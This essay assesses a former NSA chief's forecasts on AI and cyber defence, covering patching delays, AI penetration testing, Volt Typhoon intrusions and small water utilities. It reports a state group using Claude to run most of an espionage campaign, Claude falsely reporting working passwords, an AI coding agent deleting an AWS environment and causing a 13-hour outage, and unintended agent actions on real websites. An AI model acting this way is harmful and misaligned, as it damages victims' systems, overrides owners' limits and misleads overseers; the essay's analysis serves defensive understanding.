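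A defender still has much to do at that point. The patch must also leave everything else working, so that people with apostrophes in their names, for example, can still log in. The software's maintainers have to review it, release it for every version still in use and tell customers. The water company then has to test it on a spare machine and choose a time when engineers can do without remote access. An attacker who finds the same flaw can skip all these steps, and can still succeed after crashing the server a few times.

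The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, tested how well machines can find and patch software flaws on their own. In the final in August 2025, the teams' automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and supplied patches for 11. Writing a patch is therefore no longer the slowest step in many cases. But the contest ended when a patch passed its tests, so it did not cover the work the water company has to do after that.

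Anthropic's results with Mythos Preview in April 2026 showed the same imbalance on a larger scale. The model found serious flaws in major operating systems and browsers, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. In a few weeks it had created work for a great many people, and maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws when Anthropic published the results. That figure exaggerates the problem, because many maintainers had only just heard about the flaws or had not heard yet.

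Fitzgerald's account of Nakasone's May talk seems to garble this episode. It describes AI models scanning code for "known vulnerabilities", including some in "systems like Linux" that had escaped detection for more than 25 years. But undetected flaws aren't known ones, and OpenBSD is a separate system from Linux. The passage paraphrases Nakasone rather than quoting him, so the mistake may not be his.

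### Will the old cycle hold?

Nakasone said that the familiar cycle of "spotting a vulnerability, testing it, patching it" won't hold up in the future. This is well supported as a claim about timing, though it can't be literally true, since someone or something will still have to do all three. Attackers were using React2Shell within a day of the patch, while larger organisations can need weeks or months to test and install a fix, as the senators' letter on AI and cyber defence pointed out. If AI makes flaws much easier to find, more fixes will be waiting for testing and installation, the stage where defenders are slowest.

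This may not transform cyber attack as quickly as he implies. Exploits were the way in for only 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, so even perfect patching would leave most other routes open, such as deceptive phone calls. Kutscher says that basic human and organisational failures cause the vast majority of successful intrusions. AI had not caused a large increase in attacks by mid-2026 either. SiliconANGLE reports that CrowdStrike's count of intrusions rose only about 4% in the year to June, even though the company had started to include automated attacks. CrowdStrike attributes this to attackers putting more effort into fewer campaigns.

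AI-assisted use of zero-days may still increase. In February 2026 CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told CyberScoop that he expected an explosion within three to nine months, a period that falls mostly after the June cut-off. Nakasone's conclusion doesn't depend on whether that happens, because attackers already exploit many flaws before a patch exists. The sensible response in either case is to fix urgent flaws faster and arrange the network so that one unpatched machine doesn't expose the rest.

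### Penetration testing by language models

In his most specific forecast, Nakasone told the Secureframe summit that language models would do "a lot of" *penetration testing* and red teaming within the next couple of years. Organisations pay penetration testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses they find, while red teams imitate a particular adversary. Nakasone said models could review large amounts of code and simulate last year's intrusions on today's networks.

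This is one of his safer predictions. Much of a penetration test consists of repeatedly searching for weaknesses and confirming them, which models already do well, and by saying "a lot" he allows for some human work. People still have to agree which systems are off limits, make sure a test doesn't stop the pumps, and judge which findings matter to the business.

The benefit is less certain. Many organisations test once a year because testers are expensive, and cheaper tests could let them test every week. A water company with two technicians might then receive 50 reports of flaws a week instead of 50 a year, but fix no more than before. Automated testing helps most where the same tool can also rank the findings and prepare the repairs.

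### New encryption

In the same talk, Nakasone made a similar argument about encryption. He thought a quantum computer able to threaten today's methods would arrive before the mid-2030s, the date people used to give. He didn't doubt that Americans could develop algorithms to resist it, but said, "The question is, how do we integrate it?"

Events have since supported him, though the danger unexpectedly came from AI rather than quantum computers. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

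The replacement encryption standards already exist but still have to be installed. Both companies brought forward their own switch, but only to the first half of 2027, and few organisations have as many engineers. Replacing encryption is in one respect harder than patching an ordinary flaw, because the machines at both ends of a connection have to support the new method. A water company, for example, can't switch by itself if the controller on a remote pump supports only the old one. The companies also haven't named any algorithms or disclosed their methods. This keeps the details from attackers but leaves most defenders unable to tell which of their systems to change first.

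## AI agents and the defence of critical infrastructure

Nakasone expects AI to do more than speed up human intruders. In a speech at DistrictCon in February 2025, he asked how far off "an agent that's going to move through your network" might be, CyberScoop reported. Such an agent would adapt to the network's layout, evade its defences and choose its own targets. He also predicted cyberattacks that would "down platforms with ones and zeros". In military usage, *platforms* are aircraft, ships and vehicles, so he was forecasting physical effects as well as theft. Both forecasts matter for *critical infrastructure*, the systems whose failure would endanger the public, such as water, power, hospitals and telecommunications.

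### How close the agent is

Much of this agent existed within seven months. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude, Anthropic's model, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

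People did the rest and made the most important decisions. They chose which organisations to target, approved the step from scouting to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided what data to take. The percentage therefore measures Claude's share of the work, not its control over the operation. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes.

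Claude's actions matched parts of Nakasone's forecast. It mapped the networks it entered, worked out which passwords opened which systems and moved between those systems. It also picked out valuable databases by itself, though only inside organisations that people had chosen. Anthropic describes little evasion of the victims' own defences. GAO described a case that offers better evidence of evasion, in which an attacker's agents tested malicious code against security products.

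Claude was also unreliable. It reported obtaining passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Defenders shouldn't count on it lasting, because this was a 2025 model and models have improved a great deal since.

### Physical damage

There is less evidence that code alone can disable aircraft or ships. When The Record asked Nakasone in March 2025 whether cyber operations were starting to destroy physical things, he called this a key trend and cited the pagers that exploded in the hands of Hezbollah members in 2024. But those pagers exploded because someone had hidden explosives in them, so they are an example of tampering with a supply chain rather than of destruction by code. Malicious code has damaged machinery since at least 2010, when researchers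 discovered Stuxnet, which wrecked centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant. The trend is older than Nakasone suggested, and cases like Stuxnet are still rare.

The closest recent evidence comes from American water systems. CISA counted more than 100 that attackers targeted in July 2026, often through industrial controllers (small computers that operate equipment such as pumps and valves) connected directly to cellular modems, according to Slashdot's *More Than 100 Water Systems Were Hit In July Cyberattacks* (2026). Minnesota officials said the attackers had targeted operating technology at over 30 systems in the state, according to McLaughlin's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026). These attacks fit Nakasone's broader worry about physical effects, but an exposed pump controller is a much easier target than a warship.

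### Which decisions need a person

If agents attack at machine speed, defenders have to decide how much their own agents may do without human approval. Nakasone approached this question in the March 2025 interview through the example of drones in Ukraine. Jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator, so a drone that can find a target by itself has an advantage. He told The Record that America's adversaries "have no problems with the absence of a human in the loop", while the Pentagon always keeps one for "critical and lethal targeting". The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons was looser, requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which needn't mean that a person approves every strike.

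Nakasone then separated lethal decisions from decisions inside a network. He said "perhaps not" to letting a machine decide on a lethal strike, but asked whether a machine that is looking for a flaw in a network, or patching one, always has to go back to a person. He left the question open, though the contrast suggests he would give machines more freedom inside a network.

The distinction is sensible, because people can usually undo a bad patch but not a death. There is also no time to wait for approval when an intruder moves on in 27 seconds. But patching a flaw is much riskier than finding one. Searching a private copy of a program harms nobody, while a patch that crashes a pump controller could cut off a hospital's water. A better rule might depend on how much harm a mistake could do and how easily someone could reverse it. A water company could let an agent disconnect an office laptop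 at any hour, but require an engineer's approval for anything that touches the pumps.

Kevin Mandia, the founder of the security firm Mandiant, expects people to step back much further, predicting in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2026) that within five years AI agents will do both the attacking and the defending, "with not a lot of humans in either loop." Mandia was starting an AI security company at the time. Chris Inglis, the former national cyber director, warned against removing people completely, because defenders will need to know who was responsible for a decision and why they made it. As an example, Axios cited an AI coding agent that took part of Amazon Web Services offline for 13 hours in December 2025 after determining that it was best to "delete and recreate the environment".

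Mandia and Inglis may disagree less than it seems. Inglis wants people to review what agents do, and where speed matters they can do that afterwards from a log. A log would help Amazon find out who gave the agent its permissions, but it wouldn't undo the 13 hours customers lost.

Keeping a person in the loop doesn't guarantee good decisions either. In Axios' *The Big One*, Inglis worries that officials could trust a machine's warnings enough to be willing to "push the Big Red Button". What Nakasone said about adversaries also doesn't fully fit the operators in Anthropic's case, who kept people in the loop at the main decisions, perhaps partly because the model made things up.

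### Volt Typhoon and Littleton

An agent could do the most damage in a network that an adversary has already entered. Nakasone's main example of such an adversary is Volt Typhoon. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates the group's first intrusions on the American mainland and Guam, a Pacific island with large US bases, to mid-2021. It notes that Microsoft concluded in May 2023, with medium confidence, that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

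Nakasone is more certain, telling The Record, "It's not espionage." He sees no intelligence to gather from a water network and thinks China wants Americans to have to "focus someplace else" in a crisis. When the interviewer raised Taiwan, he said his worry was miscalculation, such as a collision between aircraft that social media turns into a crisis.

He also told The Record about Littleton, a Massachusetts town of 10,000 people whose utility supplies electricity and water. He said the utility had "just discovered" Chinese hackers in its systems. In fact, it had found out 16 months earlier, when the FBI alerted it in November 2023, as CyberInsider reported. The intruders had been inside for more than 300 days. MITRE's *Dark Reading* traces the break-in to a firewall flaw that was already a year old.

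Accounts differ on how far the intruders got. *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure against Evolving Cyber Threats*, a report by the think tank CSIS, says they had access to the utility's *operational technology*, the computers that run physical equipment. MITRE says the way the utility had divided its network kept them out of those computers. Dragos (2025), the industrial security firm that helped remove them, found them active "close to" the operational technology.

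CSIS adds that they wanted operating procedures and the layout of the energy grid. Littleton did have some intelligence to gather, so Nakasone's argument is too strong as he stated it. But these details are mostly useful to someone who plans to interfere with the grid, so they support his conclusion better than his own argument does.

Littleton expelled its intruders and then changed its network to remove the advantages they had used. Nakasone thinks this is the exception. In May 2026 he said most of Volt Typhoon's presence in critical infrastructure was still in place.

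Research published in October 2026 supports him. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Volt Typhoon has infiltrated hundreds of critical infrastructure networks through a constantly changing set of hijacked devices. A company that blocks one device may soon face the same intruder through another. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a three-year operation that, according to sources, also affected Energy Department facilities. The research shows that the group kept working after the American crackdown, but it doesn't establish what share of the original intrusions remains, and Nakasone gave no figure.

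### An outage nobody intended

In February 2026 Nakasone suggested that a disaster could happen without anyone deciding to cause it. A state that has already broken into systems critical to food or water might lose control of an AI agent and trigger an outage by accident, he told Axios for *The Big One*. His remarks, with some gaps filled in, give the following argument:

1. Hostile states already have access to these systems.
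2. At least one of them will run an AI agent there. This premise is supplied.
3. The agent might do something its operators didn't intend, and have enough access to cause an outage.
4. States are reluctant to cause an outage on purpose, because they fear American retaliation.

Littleton and the other Volt Typhoon intrusions support the first premise for water, but the evidence for food is weaker. The supplied premise is the most doubtful. Volt Typhoon avoids custom tools and relies on staying hidden, so it has good reason not to use an unreliable agent in a network it has spent years getting into. But looking after hundreds of networks takes a lot of staff, and Anthropic's case shows that a Chinese state group was willing to give most of this kind of work to AI.

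An agent could do something its operators didn't intend. The agent at Amazon caused the outage while working for the system's owner. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that, during evaluations and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Whether an agent's mistake in a water network would stop the pumps depends on how well the utility has separated the pumps from other systems.

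Nakasone's premise about retaliation is only partly convincing. "The United States is going to respond," he told Axios, and not necessarily only in cyberspace. Yet officials suspect Iran-backed hackers of the 2026 attacks on water systems in at least a dozen states, according to CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* (2026). If they are right, fear of retaliation didn't stop Iran. But the attacks came during a war with the United States, when Iran had less to lose than China would in peacetime. Retaliation also requires knowing whom to punish, and in late August CISA still hadn't attributed the July attacks.

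Nakasone's other views weaken the premise further. He told The Record in 2025 that the country had "fallen behind with a deterrent approach to cyberspace". He also believes Volt Typhoon is preparing for a crisis. If so, China expects that it might at some point accept the risk of retaliation. Fear of retaliation therefore probably does more to delay a deliberate attack than to prevent one.

His warning still holds despite this objection, because an accident could happen whether or not deliberate attacks are deterred. The premise matters only to the claim, made by most of the former officials and experts Axios interviewed, that accidental escalation is at least as likely as a targeted attack. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, was surer than the others that an attack of unprecedented scale is coming, perhaps within one to five years, and named Russia as a possible culprit. An accident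 might also be hard to tell from an attack, so if Washington really would respond outside cyberspace, it could retaliate for a software error.

### Persistent defence

Nakasone's answer to these dangers is persistent defence, the domestic counterpart to Cyber Command's persistent engagement abroad. He told Axios that the work has to happen "not once, but all the time." Fitzgerald summarised the more practical advice Nakasone gave companies at the Secureframe summit in May 2026.

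He wants them to start by learning the layout of their network and what data they hold. Many organisations can't list every device they own. An engineer at Littleton told Dragos that it was "huge" just to see which machines were communicating and whether they should be. A utility that made such a list would also find any pump controller attached to a cellular modem, and could often disconnect it without buying anything.

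The next step is to make the investments with the highest return. Nakasone suggested software that monitors individual computers for suspicious behaviour, regular vulnerability scans, a secure DNS service that can block connections to known malicious sites, and a review of remote access. A scan might well have caught Littleton's year-old firewall flaw. The monitoring software is less useful for firewalls and pump controllers because it usually can't run on them.

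He also tells organisations to practise their response. They should know which parts of the network they can switch off and still operate, and be able to explain an incident quickly to people without technical training. As head of the NSA, he had 90 seconds to tell a president what had happened, why it mattered and what the government would do about it. For a water company, practice should include running the pumps by hand, which would help after an accident as much as after an attack.

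Little of this advice is new or depends on AI. That is mostly a strength, because many successful attacks are simple. AI could add the "all the time" part. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends something very similar, with AI constantly monitoring networks and helping experts repair flaws quickly. But it finds that the strongest results so far come from controlled or pilot settings.

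### Could a small utility do it?

A small utility could list its devices and rehearse a shutdown with its own staff, but it would struggle to pay for good tools and to have someone watch them at night. Littleton had help because the American Public Power Association uses government funding to pay for monitoring technology. Dragos puts the association's awards at more than $14 million for 32 utilities, an average of about $440,000 each.

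The federal AI programme that comes closest to persistent defence is Project Watershed 250, which began in Texas on 31 August 2026. *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that 13 companies, including Microsoft, Google and Dragos, are providing free services to find and fix weaknesses at water utilities. The administration may expand the programme to other states. But the pilot lasts only six months, and a utility that loses its tools in March will return to occasional repairs. It is too early to know how well the tools work.

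*US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September that the government's wider work to get AI models into infrastructure sectors was "functioning well". He also told chief executives to find out which agents run on their systems and what they may access, which is good advice given the Amazon outage. In late November the administration announced a further initiative in the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

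Greig (2026) sees less progress, writing in *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity* that federal efforts to protect utilities have stagnated. Through the initiative, Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute offer up to 500 small utilities free tools, installation and training, with no government involvement and no time limit. Their $10 million comes to $20,000 per utility if all 500 places fill up. The gap between this and Littleton's programme is large, though the comparison is rough because an extra copy of a company's own software costs it very little.

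Other private help is also small in scale. *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (Teale, 2026) reports that the Water Watch Center, launched in August, had heard from just over 100 water systems by late November. The country has roughly 50,000 community water systems. DEF CON Franklin, an initiative that pays security companies to protect rural systems, is looking for charitable grants. Its founder thinks the federal government will ultimately have to step in, according to *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems* (Geller, 2026).

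Persistent defence is therefore realistic for a small utility only if someone else does much of the work. The most plausible arrangement is a shared service that monitors hundreds of utilities and sends a technician when one needs help. Nakasone hasn't said who should pay for this, which is probably the biggest gap in his advice.

### Partnership and the dispute over Anthropic

In March 2025 Nakasone called for "radical partnerships" between the government, private companies and universities. The government has intelligence, companies control most networks, and universities have expertise that he thinks the country neglects. He runs a university institute, so he has an interest in saying so. The Littleton intrusion shows why the government and companies need each other, because the FBI knew about the intruders before the utility did, and a private company helped remove them.

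Nakasone thinks these partnerships have weakened. At RSAC in March 2026 he said "we've lost ground" in how CISA, its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative and a similar NSA centre reach out to companies, according to CyberScoop's *Former NSA chiefs worry American offensive edge in cybersecurity is slipping* (2026). That October President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate with AI firms and infrastructure operators. CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project, according to Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026). Small utilities still need an agency they know how to contact, even if a new body can coordinate policy.

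Earlier in March 2026, Nakasone objected when the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that treats a supplier as a danger to the systems that use its products. "We need Anthropic. We need OpenAI," he said at an Aspen Institute conference, and he called the decision "just not right". Axios' *Not a supply chain risk* also reports that he warned the label could undo decades of work to build trust between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley.

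Nakasone's seat on OpenAI's board makes this more persuasive, because OpenAI had just agreed a deal for use in classified Pentagon systems and stood to gain from a rival's exclusion. But OpenAI could also fear being excluded itself, so his view didn't simply go against the company's interests. His case soon grew stronger, because by June the government had used Anthropic's Mythos model to find flaws in its own classified networks, and excluding Anthropic would have made such help harder to get.

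The dispute also raised the question of what limits should apply to the government's use of such models. Nakasone said surveillance must comply with the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and presidential orders, and that lawmakers should think about how to monitor military uses of AI. These laws and orders don't settle whether a company may refuse legal uses.

### Reorganising an ageing NSA

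The NSA is creating five organisations, for AI, China, cybersecurity, combat support and global intelligence, according to a Washington Post report that Nakasone discussed in October 2026. Otto reported that Nakasone called the overhaul "probably necessary" but said its success would depend on how the agency carried it out.

Nakasone was more worried about staff. He said the average age across the government's entire national security workforce was 47. Half the workers were over 50, only 10% were under 30, and 13.5% could retire immediately. Federal cybersecurity workers also faced possible pay cuts, and he said the government had to show people that it valued their work.

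AI could make up for some of these losses. Nakasone told The Record in 2025 that intelligence agencies would need fewer linguists because machine translation had improved so much. AI seems less likely to replace the official who persuades a small utility to take a warning seriously, or the analyst who has followed one Chinese group for ten years.
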